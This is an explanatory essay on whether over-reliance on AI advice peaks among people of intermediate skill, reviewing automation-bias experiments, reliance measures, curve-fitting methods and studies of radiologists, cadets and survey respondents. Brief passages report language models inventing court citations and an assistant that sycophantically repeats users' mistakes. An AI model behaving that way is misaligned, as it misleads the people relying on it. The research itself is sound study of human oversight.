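# Is over-reliance on AI assistance worst among users of intermediate skill?

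## What over-reliance is and how a peak in the middle would show

Over-reliance on AI means accepting wrong AI advice when one could have done better without it. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues, 2017) describes a simple case, tested with 120 medical students in the last two years of their degrees. The students read the histories of imaginary patients and entered medicines into a prescribing program, which sometimes showed a false alert against a safe medicine. The researchers had told them that alerts were occasionally wrong and always needed checking, and each alert linked directly to a drug reference that would settle the matter. Students still left out the safe medicine in 229 of the 356 cases with a false alert (64%). When they worked without alerts, they left out the equivalent safe medicine 7% of the time.

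These students had similar training, so the experiment does not show who is most prone to such errors. One view is that people of intermediate skill are, because beginners stay cautious, experts recognise a bad recommendation, and people in between have gained confidence faster than judgment. The main evidence for this view is an experiment in nine countries. Another view is that over-reliance simply falls as skill rises, and a third is that experience protects hardly anyone. An experiment with IT support staff suggests that the middle group may even make the best use of AI. The answer matters to anyone who has to appoint an overseer, a person responsible for checking a model's outputs and able to reject or correct them.

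### Automation bias, complacency and aversion

*Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes reliance, which is a behavior, from trust, which is an attitude. A customer may distrust a bank's adviser and still decide that following the advice is the best option available. High scores on a trust questionnaire therefore do not establish over-reliance.

Automation bias is the tendency to let an automated recommendation replace one's own checking. The term comes from research on aviation and healthcare. The standard definition, which *Michael is better than Mehmet* quotes from Mosier and colleagues, covers both following wrong advice (a commission error) and missing a problem because the aid did not flag it (an omission error). Lyell and colleagues measured both, since each of their scenarios also contained one medicine that was dangerous for the patient.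 Students missed the danger 49% of the time without alerts and 8% of the time with alerts that worked. They missed it 78% of the time when the program flagged the wrong medicine instead of the dangerous one.

Most measures of reliance on AI capture commission errors, because they need a recommendation that a person can accept or reject. They work less well for text from a language model, because it can be partly right. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) mentions lawyers who filed a court brief containing six case citations that a model had invented. This was also a commission error, but counting clicks on an "accept" button would not measure it.

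Complacency means paying less attention to a system that usually works. According to *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*, people are least likely to catch a system's errors when it has been generally reliable, when they are doing several tasks at once and when they are near the end of their shift. Automation bias can also affect people who are paying attention. Lyell and colleagues cite experiments in which people made commission errors after viewing all the information they needed to avoid them. In their own experiment, adding to the workload with interruptions or longer scenarios did not significantly change the error rates.

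Algorithm aversion is the tendency to discount advice because it comes from an algorithm, even when the advice is better than one's own judgment. It can produce the opposite of over-reliance, under-reliance, in which people reject right advice and end with a worse answer. Under-reliance can easily be more common than over-reliance. Schemmer and colleagues asked 200 people to tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones. Participants who received plain advice switched to a wrong answer in 28% of the cases where their first answer was right and the advice was wrong, but they kept a wrong answer in 70% of the cases where the advice was right. We can't tell from these figures whether they disliked the algorithm or just trusted themselves.

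### Counting over-reliance

Advice is right or wrong, and a person accepts or rejects it. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports an experiment in which the AI was right 75% of the time. The table shows each of the four combinations as a share of all decisions (the shares for accepted advice were calculated by subtraction).

| | Person accepts | Person rejects |
|---|---|---|
| **Advice right** | Appropriate: 54.2% | Possible under-reliance: 20.8% |
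| **Advice wrong** | Possible over-reliance: 15.3% | Appropriate: 9.7% |

Participants rejected 28% of the right advice and 39% of the wrong advice, so they could tell the two apart, but only slightly. If they had accepted everything, 75% of their decisions would have been appropriate instead of 64%. Richer displays of the advice raised the share of appropriate decisions from 61.8% to 66.9%, but only because people accepted more of it, without getting any better at telling right advice from wrong.

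An acceptance rate alone is therefore not very informative. *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with ten recommendations, seven of them right. Someone who accepts seven can be 100%, 80%, 60% or 40% accurate, depending on which seven they accept.

Accepting wrong advice may not be over-reliance, because the person might have got the case wrong alone. To check, Schemmer and colleagues had people answer, see the advice, then answer again. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments, 20 of which used this two-step procedure. Still, ten of the 22 took a view of reliance that treats every acceptance of wrong advice as over-reliance, even by people who were wrong to begin with. Schoeffer and colleagues point out that with this procedure people may cling to their first answer, and that many real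 jobs don't have people answer before seeing advice. Comparing people with advice to people without it avoids both problems, but it gives only averages, so it can't identify which answers the advice made wrong.

An invented example shows how much the common measures can differ. Ana and Ben each answer 100 yes/no questions with an AI adviser that is right on 80 of them. Without the adviser, Ana would get 60% right and Ben 90%, both on the questions where the advice is right and on those where it is wrong. Where the advice is right, Ana starts with 32 wrong answers and switches to the advice on 24 of them, while Ben starts with 8 and switches on 3. Where the advice is wrong, Ana gives up 3 of her 12 right answers and Ben gives up 9 of his 18.

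| Measure | Formula | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch rate | answers changed after advice ÷ all cases | 27/100 = 27% | 12/100 = 12% |
| Wrong-advice acceptance | wrong advice that ends up as the final answer ÷ all wrong advice | 11/20 = 55% | 11/20 = 55% |
| Yielding rate | right answers turned wrong by wrong advice ÷ right first answers that met wrong advice | 3/12 = 25% | 9/18 = 50% |
| Added errors | error rate on wrongly advised cases − unaided error rate | 55% − 40% = 15 points | 55% − 10% = 45 points |

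Ana changes her mind more than twice as often as Ben, and she is the one who gains. Her score rises from 60 to 81, while his falls from 90 to 84. A high switch rate need not be over-reliance, because a person who is often wrong often has good reason to switch. The picture stays the same under the formula that He, Kuiper and Gadiraju (2023), in *Knowing About Knowing*, use, which divides switches by the cases where person and AI first disagree: Ana still switches more, 61% to 46%. Wrong-advice acceptance fails to separate the two at all, since Ana would have made 8 of her 11 errors without help from anyone. The yielding rate does separate them. (It equals one minus what Schemmer and colleagues call relative self-reliance.)

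Researchers disagree on when acceptance becomes excessive. *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (Figliè, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) lists three criteria, which give different results for Ana and Ben. Under one, people are over-reliant if they agree with the AI more often than the AI is right. Ana and Ben both are, since they end up agreeing with it 83 and 86 times. Under another, people are over-reliant if they accept wrong advice more readily than right advice, and neither Ana nor Ben does. The third takes people's first answers into account, and only Ben is over-reliant under it, because he drops right answers for wrong advice (50%) more readily than he drops wrong answers for right advice (38%).

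The choice of measure can even create a peak. If wrong advice never leads anyone to a right answer, added errors equal unaided accuracy multiplied by the yielding rate. For Ben, that is 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. If three groups have unaided accuracies of 50%, 70% and 90%, and yielding rates that fall with skill (60%, 50% and 20%), their added errors are 30, 35 and 18 percentage points. The middle group gains the most errors even though it yields less often than the beginners, because it has more right answers to lose. That peak matters to anyone worried about damage, but it isn't evidence that a little skill makes people more credulous.

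### Skill, AI knowledge and tool experience

"Intermediate" is used to mean the middle of at least three different scales. Task skill is how well a person does the task unaided, AI knowledge is what they know about how AI works and where it fails, and tool experience is how long and how much they have used a particular system. A radiologist can be excellent at reading scans, know nothing about how image classifiers fail, and have used the software for only a week. A peak on one scale therefore doesn't imply anything about the others. The mechanisms would also differ, because task skill helps a person see that an answer is wrong, while AI knowledge helps them guess where errors are likely.

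Years of experience are a weak measure of skill at a task. People improve at different speeds, some stop improving, and a long career may include few cases of the kind being tested. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a mammography experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues sorted 27 radiologists into three groups by experience. When the AI's suggestion was correct, the groups' accuracy differed by no more than three percentage points. The correct suggestions may have hidden real differences in skill, but these figures don't show that the groups differed much.

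Self-ratings have a different weakness, which is that they mix skill with confidence. The case for a peak in the middle depends on poor calibration, meaning that people's confidence doesn't match how often they are right. A peak along a scale of self-rated expertise could therefore simply be a peak among overconfident people. Raees and Papangelis found that researchers mostly record expertise as a fixed self-report. They also found that 20 of their 22 experiments used lay participants or crowd workers, which leaves almost no participants at the upper end of the skill range.

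### What a study needs

To detect a peak, researchers need at least three levels of skill. Suppose the true yielding rates are 30% for novices, 50% for the middle group and 20% for experts. A comparison of novices with experts finds a modest decline and misses the peak. Splitting everyone into a lower and an upper half does not help, because half the middle group lands on each side. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) reports results for high-ability and low-ability participants. With only two averages, such a design can show that ability makes a difference, but not that reliance peaks in the middle.

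Each skill level also needs enough people. Lyell and colleagues calculated that they needed 120 participants to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 25 points. Each student in their study worked both with and without alerts, so they could compare students with themselves. Comparisons between skill groups are noisier because the groups consist of different people, and a peak requires two such comparisons. Weak performers also each contribute little data to the yielding rate, because they have few right answers to give up.

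Studies should assign wrong advice to cases at random. A real AI system tends to fail on particular kinds of case, and if those are also hard for people, its errors will coincide with errors that people would have made anyway. Lyell and colleagues avoided this by randomly assigning scenarios to have correct alerts, incorrect alerts or none. The scenarios without alerts also provided the unaided baseline needed to measure added errors. Dratsch and colleagues deliberately gave wrong suggestions for 12 of the last 40 mammograms, but *Augmentation or erosion?* compares wrongly advised cases with correctly advised ones. A drop in accuracy between the two combines the harm of wrong advice with the loss of correct advice, so it will usually overstate added errors.

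### Testing for a peak

When skill is a score and not a set of bands, researchers usually look for a peak with a quadratic regression. They fit a curve of the form

reliance = a + b × skill + c × skill²

and take a statistically significant negative *c* as proof that reliance rises and then falls. Uri Simonsohn's *Two Lines* (2018) argues that this inference is invalid. A logarithmic curve rises for ever, only more and more slowly, yet in some scenarios the quadratic method wrongly finds a turn in such a curve 100% of the time.

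Simonsohn (2025), in *Bending Over Backwards*, explains the failure with a study of AI use and creativity at work. The study covered 188 employees, who rated their own AI use from 1 to 7 and whose supervisors rated their creativity. The squared term for AI use was significant, and the study's author concluded that moderate use was best. But 38% of the employees scored below 2 on AI use, and fewer than 10% scored 6 or more. Creativity rose steeply with AI use among the light users and then levelled off. A quadratic curve cannot level off and stay level, so it fitted the steep part, where most of the data lay, and turned down at the far end. When Simonsohn removed the employees who scored below 2, the downturn disappeared. A quadratic curve could show the same false peak in any study where reliance rises with early knowledge and then stays flat.

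His alternative fits one straight line to low values and another to high values, and checks whether they slope in opposite directions. His published code, *Two-Lines Test of U-Shapes*, gives the exact procedure, which runs as follows for a suspected peak in over-reliance.

1. Fit a flexible smooth curve of over-reliance against skill.
2. Ignore the lowest and highest tenth of skill scores, and find the curve's highest point among the rest.
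3. Mark the flat region around that point: all the skill scores at which the curve, plus one standard error (a measure of its uncertainty), exceeds the maximum.
4. Split the data at the median of the flat region, fit a line to each side, and note the strength of evidence for each slope, z₁ on the left and z₂ on the right, ignoring signs.
5. Move the split to the quantile z₂ ÷ (z₁ + z₂) of the flat region. If z₁ is 6 and z₂ is 2, the split goes to the 25th percentile, which hands more data to the weaker right-hand line. Simonsohn calls this the Robin Hood procedure.
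6. Fit the two lines again at the new split, without forcing them to meet.
7. Conclude that there is a peak only if the left line rises, the right line falls, and each slope is significant on its own at the 5% level.

Applied to the creativity data, the test gave no support for a peak (p = .81).

The split point has to be chosen carefully. janhove (2014), in *Calibrating p-values in 'flexible' piecewise regression models*, warns that trying every possible breakpoint and keeping the best-fitting one raises the risk of finding a bend where none exists. Simonsohn's rule also uses the data, but it sets a single split by formula, and he checked its error rate in simulations. Simonsohn (2017) acknowledges in *Two-lines* that a reader, Yair Heller, still found false positives in about 20% of samples when the data were noisier on one side of the split than on the other. The current code fixes this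 by using standard errors that allow for unequal noise.

If a study includes few experts, the right-hand line will be uncertain, so a negative result may mean that the test missed a real decline. With only three skill bands there are no lines to fit, but over-reliance in the middle band still has to be significantly higher than in each of the other two.

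## The case that a little knowledge brings the most reliance

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), two scholars of international security, make the fullest case for a peak in the middle. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, they argue that people's reliance on AI depends on their "background" in it, meaning what they know about AI, how much they have heard about it and how much they have used it. They expect people with no background to be wary, because unfamiliar technology often provokes fear. Those with a limited background would rely on AI most, since they have learned enough to think they understand it but too little to recognise its limits. Those with a substantial background would know when an algorithm is useful and when to check it, so their reliance would roughly match the system's performance. Horowitz and Kahn mention language models that invent citations. Someone who doesn't know this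 happens won't think to check whether an article exists.

They also appeal to the "hype cycle", a popular account in which a new technology first attracts inflated expectations and then disappoints people. This supports their argument less well than it seems to, because in their version of the cycle people become overconfident again once the technology has matured.

The argument is about people's knowledge of AI and experience with the tools, not their skill at the task. Even if it is right, it doesn't follow that people with intermediate skill at their jobs are the ones who over-rely.

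### What a little learning does to confidence

The argument draws on the "beginner's bubble", a surge of overconfidence after a little experience. Sanchez and Dunning (2018), in *Overconfidence among beginners*, report six studies of how confidence changes as people learn. In four of them, participants learned to make judgments from several unreliable cues, for example by diagnosing invented "zombie diseases" from symptoms. Complete beginners were not overconfident. Annie Duke's short summary of the research, *Bad News in the Event of a Zombie Apocalypse*, reports that participants were initially right 55% of the time and put their own accuracy at 50%. After a few cases, their confidence quickly overtook their accuracy. Sanchez and Dunning attributed this to the error-filled theories that participants had formed from those few cases. Later cases conflicted with the theories, and confidence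 levelled off for a while as accuracy slowly improved. Then confidence began to rise again.

So overconfidence shrank because accuracy was catching up, not because confidence fell. The same pattern appears in a much larger body of evidence on what the public knows about science. *Intermediate levels of scientific knowledge are associated with overconfidence and negative attitudes* (Lackner, Francisco and colleagues, 2023) draws on four large surveys from Europe and the United States, spanning 30 years. People marked scientific statements as true or false, or answered "don't know". A wrong answer suggests that someone thought they knew, so the study measured overconfidence by people's tendency to answer wrongly instead of choosing "don't know". Overconfidence was highest at intermediate levels of knowledge.

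An earlier version of the work gives a formula. Francisco, Lackner and Gonçalves-Sá (2019), in *A little knowledge is a dangerous thing*, used 84,469 interviews from 34 countries, with a pool of 13 true/false statements. Let k be the share of statements a person got right, and c the person's confidence, inferred from how rarely they answered "don't know". The fitted curve is approximately

c = −k² + 2k + 0.1

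Confidence keeps rising with knowledge, but more and more slowly. Overconfidence, the gap between confidence and knowledge (k), is k − k² + 0.1. It starts at 0.1, peaks at 0.35 when people get half the statements right, and then shrinks. If people rely on AI in proportion to how well they think they understand it, these results predict that reliance will rise with knowledge and then flatten. Reliance will peak in the middle only if something else makes better-informed people rely on AI less, such as knowing about particular ways in which it fails.

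The measure also has a problem, because guessing alone can produce a peak. Of two people who know nothing about science, one might answer "don't know" to all 13 statements and score zero, while the other guesses every time and gets six or seven right. The guesser lands in the middle of the knowledge scale with six or seven wrong answers, so guessing raises both measured knowledge and measured overconfidence. LIP's *With little knowledge comes great confidence* (2023), a press release from the Portuguese laboratory that led the study, reports that the researchers also used two direct measures of confidence and again found that confidence grew faster than knowledge. They caution that their metric may not generalise beyond scientific knowledge and that the study does not establish causes.

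The Learning Scientists' *"Blips" of Knowledge Reduce Accuracy and Increase Confidence* describes an experiment on medical diagnosis in which some participants received a brief review of common illnesses, while others took the test with the book open. The people with the brief review made the least accurate diagnoses and were the most overconfident. They also felt no need to learn more about a patient's symptoms when they had the chance. Overseeing AI requires checking too, so if a short course on AI had the same effect, it would make people worse at supervising it.

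Horowitz and Kahn call their prediction a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect. The label is confusing because Justin Kruger and David Dunning reported in 1999 that the weakest performers at tasks such as logic and grammar overestimated themselves most. They suggested that people need the same competence to do a task well and to notice that they are doing it badly. Applied to AI, this would make those who know least the most overconfident, which is a rival to the view that Horowitz and Kahn defend.

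Researchers also dispute how much of the original effect is real. Studies usually sort people into quarters by test score and compare each quarter's average score with its average self-estimate. But scores depend partly on luck. Some people land in the bottom quarter because they had a bad day, and their self-estimates then look inflated even if they describe their usual ability correctly. *Skill and self-knowledge* reports a study that avoided this problem by measuring skill on a separate block of trials. Less skilled people still overestimated their scores more (the correlation between skill and error was about −0.4), but differences in self-knowledge contributed almost nothing to this. People are generally poor at estimating how they did, so those with low scores tend to guess too high and those with high scores too low. Magnus and Peresetsky (2022), in *A Statistical Explanation of the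 Dunning–Kruger Effect*, point to the limits of the scale, since a person who scores zero can only overestimate and a person with full marks can only underestimate.

These objections apply less to the beginner's bubble. Sanchez and Dunning compared early cases with later ones without sorting people by their scores, so bad luck on a test cannot explain the surge in confidence. The bubble is decent evidence that confidence can grow faster than ability after a little practice, but it does not show whether this makes people rely on AI.

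### Confidence in oneself and confidence in the AI

People who overrate their own skill can be expected to listen to advice less. A beginner with a bad theory of zombie diseases would presumably prefer that theory to an AI's diagnosis even when the AI was right, which is under-reliance. He, Kuiper and Gadiraju found this pattern among 249 people: those who overestimated their own competence tended to discount good AI advice. In *Beyond the Steeper Curve*, a review of research on AI and self-assessment, Koch (2026) cites their result against the popular idea that AI simply pushes everyone towards overconfidence and over-reliance. Horowitz and Kahn themselves predicted that people who were more confident at the task would be less influenced by advice.

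The argument therefore depends on a different kind of overconfidence. People with a little knowledge of AI would have to overrate their ability to judge when it deserves trust, and also err on the side of trusting it. Someone who has read a few articles about invented citations may be just as overconfident but conclude that chatbots are useless. A little knowledge can lead people to overrate AI or to underrate it, and the beginner's bubble doesn't predict which.

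The closest evidence comes from Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024), in *Performance and Metacognition Disconnect when Reasoning in Human-AI Interaction*. They gave 246 people in the United States 20 logic problems from the law school admission test and required them to send ChatGPT (running GPT-4o) at least one message per problem. Participants averaged 13.0 correct answers, compared with 13.65 for ChatGPT alone and 9.5 for an earlier sample of 3,543 people who worked without AI. Participants thought they had got 16.5 right and that ChatGPT would have got 17.7 by itself, so they overrated the AI about as much as they overrated themselves. This is unsurprising, since 59% of them relied heavily on ChatGPT and mostly pasted in the questions without examining the answers.

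Participants also rated their own AI literacy on a 31-item questionnaire. Those who reported more technical understanding of AI overestimated their scores more (a correlation of 0.21). The correlation was similar, at 0.20, when Fernandes and colleagues repeated the study with 245 AI users and offered money for accurate self-estimates. Technical understanding had no detectable relation to actual scores in either study. The questionnaire's other two parts, on critical appraisal and practical use, had weaker links with overestimation, and only one of their four correlations across the two studies was statistically significant.

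If Horowitz and Kahn are right, the people who know most about AI should judge it best. But in the study by Fernandes and colleagues, people who knew more about AI overrated their test scores more, with no sign of a peak. The correlation of 0.2 is small, accounting for about 4% of the variation, and because it measures only a straight-line trend, it could miss a decline among a few real experts. The questionnaire is also meant for non-experts. If its top scorers were only moderately knowledgeable, overrating might still decline among people who know more. Self-report is a bigger worry, as Fernandes and colleagues acknowledge, because people who overrate their test scores may also overrate their knowledge of AI.

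AI may not have caused the overestimation, either. In the second study, a control group without AI overestimated their scores by 3.9 points, and the AI users overestimated theirs by 3.8. On other tasks, people underestimate their scores. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) reports an experiment with 704 people who, on average, underestimated their final test scores in all five conditions, by between 0.5 and 0.9 of a point out of six. Whether they had used AI made no significant difference.

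Overrating a finished set of answers is also different from accepting a wrong answer. To test whether a little knowledge of AI leads people to follow its advice, researchers have to give people that advice and record how they respond.

### The experiment in nine countries

Horowitz and Kahn did this on a large scale, surveying about 1,000 adults in each of nine countries (Australia, Britain, China, France, Japan, Russia, South Korea, Sweden and the United States). The samples represented all adults, except in China and Russia, where they represented urban adults. The researchers registered their hypotheses in advance, so they did not find a peak first and explain it afterwards.

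The task was to decide whether an aircraft belonged to one's own country's military or to an adversary's, using a guide to its distinguishing features. Participants began with five practice rounds, with no time limit and immediate feedback. Ten real rounds followed, in which they had 10 or 7 seconds and parts of the aircraft were hidden. The first five were easier than the last five. After each answer, a "team member" usually gave an opinion, and participants could then keep their answer or change it. Four things about the advice varied at random:

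- whether any advice came at all;
- whether it came from an AI algorithm or a human analyst;
- whether the adviser had "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still being tested and trained;
- whether the advice was right or wrong.

Afterwards, participants answered questions about AI, whose answers Horowitz and Kahn combined into an index from 0 to 1. Familiarity, meaning exposure to AI through news, friends, study or work, made up two fifths of the index. Experience made up another two fifths and covered programming, use of applications such as translation tools and digital assistants, and whether people recognised these as AI. Knowledge, measured by two quiz questions, made up only one fifth because the questions were so hard that just 25 of 9,016 people got both fully right. Most of the index therefore reflects what people reported about themselves, and it mixes AI knowledge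 with tool experience.

Horowitz and Kahn used a logistic regression (a regression for yes/no outcomes) to model the switch rate after AI advice. The model included the index and its square, along with controls such as age, education, country and practice score. They then calculated the predicted switch rate for a typical person at different points on each scale.

| Scale | Lowest score | Peak | Highest score |
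|---|---|---|---|
| Whole AI background index | 20% | 25% | 16% |
| Familiarity only | 19% | 29% | 22% |
| Knowledge only | 22% | 25% | 16% |
| Experience only | 20% | 25% | 18% |

All four curves rise and then fall, as the theory predicts. The rise is largest for familiarity, which mostly reflects what people say they have heard or done. It is just three points on the quiz, the only part that tests knowledge directly. If people rely on AI more because they know a little and overrate what they know, familiarity may well capture this better than the quiz, because it includes people who have heard a lot about AI but understood little. But the larger rise could also come from a general tendency to give positive answers and go along with suggestions.

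The abstract of the journal version of *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2024) repeats the preprint's claim that automation bias appears at lower levels of knowledge "before leveling off" at the highest levels. For over-reliance to be worst among intermediate users, it would have to fall at the highest levels, not just level off.

### Where the fitted curve turns

The 2023 version gives the coefficients for the whole index, 1.289 for the index and −1.547 for its square. These are enough to reconstruct the curve. The calculations that follow are not in the paper. A quadratic curve b·x + c·x² turns where x = −b ÷ 2c, which here is 1.289 ÷ 3.094, or about 0.42. Starting from the published 20% at an index of zero, the rest of the curve looks like this:

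| AI background index | What lies there | Predicted switch rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | lowest possible score | 20% |
| 0.20 | median respondent | 23% |
| 0.31 | three quarters of respondents score below this | 24% |
| 0.42 | peak of the fitted curve | 25% |
| 0.60 | | 24% |
| 0.83 | curve returns to its starting level | 20% |
| 0.86 | highest observed score | 19% |
| 1.00 | highest possible score | 16% |

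The published 16% is the predicted rate for an index of 1.0, and nobody scored that high. The maximum in the summary statistics is 0.86, and at that score the model predicts practically the same switch rate as for people with no AI background. (The figure 0.900 appears at one point in the text, but the predicted rate there would be almost the same, about 19%.) The fall from the peak is therefore about six points, not nine, and even that depends on very few people. The average score was 0.23 with a standard deviation of 0.15, so a score of 0.83 is four standard deviations above the mean.

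The peak is also higher up the scale than "middle" suggests, because the fitted curve rises throughout the range below 0.42, where more than three quarters of respondents scored. When Horowitz and Kahn plotted average switch rates without controls, the rate peaked at about 0.2, near the mean and median, then declined and levelled out beyond 0.31. They attribute the difference to the controls, the country effects and the clustered standard errors. The first two could move the peak, but clustering changes only the uncertainty around the curve.

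The two versions can't both be right about where people rely most, and there is reason to suspect the model. It uses a squared term rather than Simonsohn's two-lines test, so it could show a downturn where switching only levels off. The squared term is statistically significant, at 2.4 times its standard error, but this is much weaker evidence that the relation turns downwards than that it bends, for which the evidence is good. The raw plot does show a decline, though it doesn't control for age, country or education, all of which could vary with AI background.

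Missing answers may affect the results for people who know least about AI. The model uses only 26,214 of the 39,903 rounds with AI advice, apparently because it requires scores for political views and attitudes to AI, and many respondents lacked one or the other. The attitude questions allowed "don't know", and people who had barely heard of AI probably chose that answer most often. If so, the model leaves out many of the people whose wariness it is supposed to measure.

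The theory also predicts that knowing a little about AI should make people more willing to follow an algorithm but not a human analyst. Horowitz and Kahn did not test this in these models, because they fitted the curve only to rounds with AI advice. If people with a middling AI background also deferred more often to human analysts, the curve would need another explanation, such as attention. Respondents who hurried through the survey could easily have kept every first answer and then reported no experience of anything, which would make people who know nothing about AI look cautious.

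### Switching and over-reliance

Even if the peak is real, it is a peak in switching answers after any AI advice, right or wrong, and switching away from a wrong answer is good.

The study's design makes it possible to estimate how much harm the extra switching did, though the paper doesn't include this calculation either. There were only two possible answers, and each kind of advice was right as often as it was wrong, so the AI should have contradicted everyone in about half of the rounds, no matter how good they were at the task. If people seldom abandoned an answer that the AI had just confirmed, a switch rate of 25% means that they switched to the AI's answer in about half of all disagreements. People with the least AI background did so in about 40%.

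Switching to the AI's answer is a mistake only when one's first answer was right. Participants got an average of 2.65 of the five practice rounds right, or 53%, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. If they did as well in the real rounds, which is a generous assumption because those were harder, the person would be right in 53% of disagreements and the AI in 47%. At the peak, five extra switches per 100 rounds would then change 2.65 right answers to wrong and 2.35 wrong answers to right, a net loss of about 0.3 right answers. The extra switching did almost no harm on average because most people's answers and the AI's advice were both little better than guesses.

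This reliance was not obviously unreasonable either. Horowitz and Kahn told participants that some of the advisers had been tested extensively, but this description was unrelated to whether the advice was right. A person who can barely tell the aircraft apart, and has no reason to doubt the description, should probably follow the advice.

Horowitz and Kahn report one comparison that takes right and wrong advice into account. It covers only people who got fewer than 60% of the practice rounds right, and counts only switches that corrected a wrong answer or spoiled a right one. About 50% of these switches were corrections at the lowest levels of AI background, and nearly 70% were at the highest. That supports the claim that people who know AI well use it better, but gives less support to the claim that over-reliance peaks among people who know a little. Switching could peak there even if over-reliance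 did not. If 60% of the switches at the peak were corrections, halfway between the two figures, then 40% of a 25% switch rate would be harmful, or 10% of rounds. At the lowest background, 50% of a 20% switch rate would be harmful, also 10% of rounds. This calculation is only an illustration, because it applies figures for weaker participants to everyone's switch rates.

Task skill gave a different pattern from AI background. Participants who got no practice rounds right switched after AI advice more than 25% of the time. The rate fell as practice scores rose, down to 18% for those who got all five right. The best performers also paid more attention to what they knew about the adviser: they switched about 20% of the time when the AI had been extensively tested and 16% when it had not, while the weakest performers made little distinction. (Human analysts with extensive testing were an exception,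 since everyone followed them at about the same rate, roughly 24%.)

When skill is measured as ability at the job, reliance in the same experiment falls as skill rises, with no peak in the middle. The AI contradicted weak and strong participants equally often, so the decline is a real difference in their willingness to defer. Strong participants did not necessarily lose fewer right answers, because they had more to lose. If the weakest were right half the time and the best 80% of the time, and neither group could tell good advice from bad, the weakest would switch from a right answer to a wrong one in about 13% of rounds and the best in about 14%. The best performers could presumably spot some of the bad advice, however, and five practice rounds are a crude test of skill. The experiment does show that less skilled people deferred more, and that deferring did many of them little harm.

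### A second test, with cadets

In a later study, *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) counted wrong advice separately. In 2025 they gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the United States Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people from the original survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. They used only the easier rounds, so that participants could have checked the advice themselves. The survey respondents followed wrong AI advice in 9.0% of all trials and the cadets in 3.9%. When only the trials with wrong advice were counted, and after adjusting for other differences, the estimated rates were 18.2% and 8.3%.

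AI background did not predict who followed wrong advice, which is the outcome the theory is about (coefficient 0.069, standard error 0.116). But the model had no squared term, so it could have missed a peak at intermediate levels of AI background if the rise and fall cancelled out. With 870 trials, the study could also have missed a modest effect.

The cadets' switching rate also fits the original curve poorly. They averaged 0.41 on the AI background index, compared with 0.25 for the public. The curve fitted in 2023 peaks at almost exactly 0.41, so the cadets should have switched more than the public. They switched less, after 14% of all advice, from humans or AI, compared with 23% for the public. Kahn and colleagues describe the cadets as further along the curve, towards well-judged reliance. That fits the raw plot, which peaks near 0.2, but not the fitted curve. The comparison is rough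 because the new index gives the quiz more weight and includes an added question about technical degrees.

The two groups also differed in more than AI background. The cadets had military training, 72% of them were men (43% in the public sample), and they took the survey three years later, after chatbots had become common. They were also far better at the task, getting 77% of practice rounds right compared with the public's 52%. Practice scores did not significantly predict who followed wrong advice after controlling for group membership, but five rounds measure an individual's skill poorly, and the gap between the groups was large. The cadets may have resisted bad advice simply because they could identify the aircraft themselves.

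## The case that the least skilled over-rely most

The cadets' results fit the simpler view that people catch wrong advice when they are good at the task. To reject a wrong diagnosis, a doctor has to form their own, notice that the two conflict, and judge that their own is better supported. Each step draws on the same knowledge as making a diagnosis. A doctor without that knowledge has no basis for rejecting the advice, so on this view over-reliance is worst among beginners and falls steadily as skill rises.

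### Why checking should take the skill of doing

Arnold and colleagues put forward the theory of technology dominance in 1998. As *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) summarises it, people with limited experience of a task are more prone to over-rely on automation. The same paper cites Dreiseitl and Binder's 2005 finding that less experienced physicians were more likely to revise a diagnosis when a decision support system disagreed with it. This finding is only limited support for the theory, because less experienced physicians have more mistakes to correct, so more of their revisions may be justified.

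The argument is also weaker for tasks where answers are easier to check than to produce. Someone who can't solve a crossword clue can still see that a proposed answer doesn't fit the grid. The medical students who left out safe medicines because of false alerts had a drug reference one click away, so they mostly lacked the habit of checking rather than the ability. The argument is strongest where the only way to check an answer is to do the task again, as when reading a scan. Medical imaging, where most of the evidence comes from, should therefore favour the argument.

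Less skilled people may have a further disadvantage with chatbots, because the quality of the advice can depend on the person asking. *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy* (2026) reports an experiment in which people ranked items by their importance for survival and then consulted an AI assistant. People whose first rankings were less accurate received worse advice, and the more of their own mistakes the assistant repeated, the worse their final rankings were. Less skilled people could therefore accept more wrong advice than others even if they are no more credulous.

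The argument predicts that the yielding rate falls with skill, meaning that more skilled people give up a smaller share of their right answers. It doesn't predict that they lose fewer right answers in total. Liu (2026), in *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance*, points out that competence gives people more right answers to preserve but doesn't guarantee that they preserve them.

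### Radiologists at three levels of experience

The best-known evidence comes from *Automation Bias in Mammography*, an experiment by Dratsch, Chen and colleagues. Twenty-seven radiologists assigned each of 50 mammograms to a category in BI-RADS, a standard system for describing what a breast image shows. The researchers chose a suggested category for each mammogram, made 12 of the suggestions wrong, and presented them all as the output of an AI system. The group sizes in the table come from *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America.

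| Experience | Radiologists | Accuracy with right advice | Accuracy with wrong advice (standard deviation) | "Degree of bias" towards suggestions that were too high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% (14.0) | 4.0 |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% (11.6) | 2.4 |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% (9.1) | 1.2 |

Accuracy with wrong advice rises with experience, but the middle group is only 5 points better than the novices and almost 21 points worse than the most experienced group. The standard error of the smaller gap, calculated from the standard deviations, is about 5.5 points, so that gap could easily be chance. The figures fit a steady improvement equally well as a pattern in which novices and the middle group are equally vulnerable and only long experience helps.

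The last column scores how far readers leaned towards the suggested category when it was higher than the true one. On this measure, the moderately experienced readers did differ significantly from the novices (p = .044), and their score was closer to the experts'. Neither measure shows a peak in the middle group.

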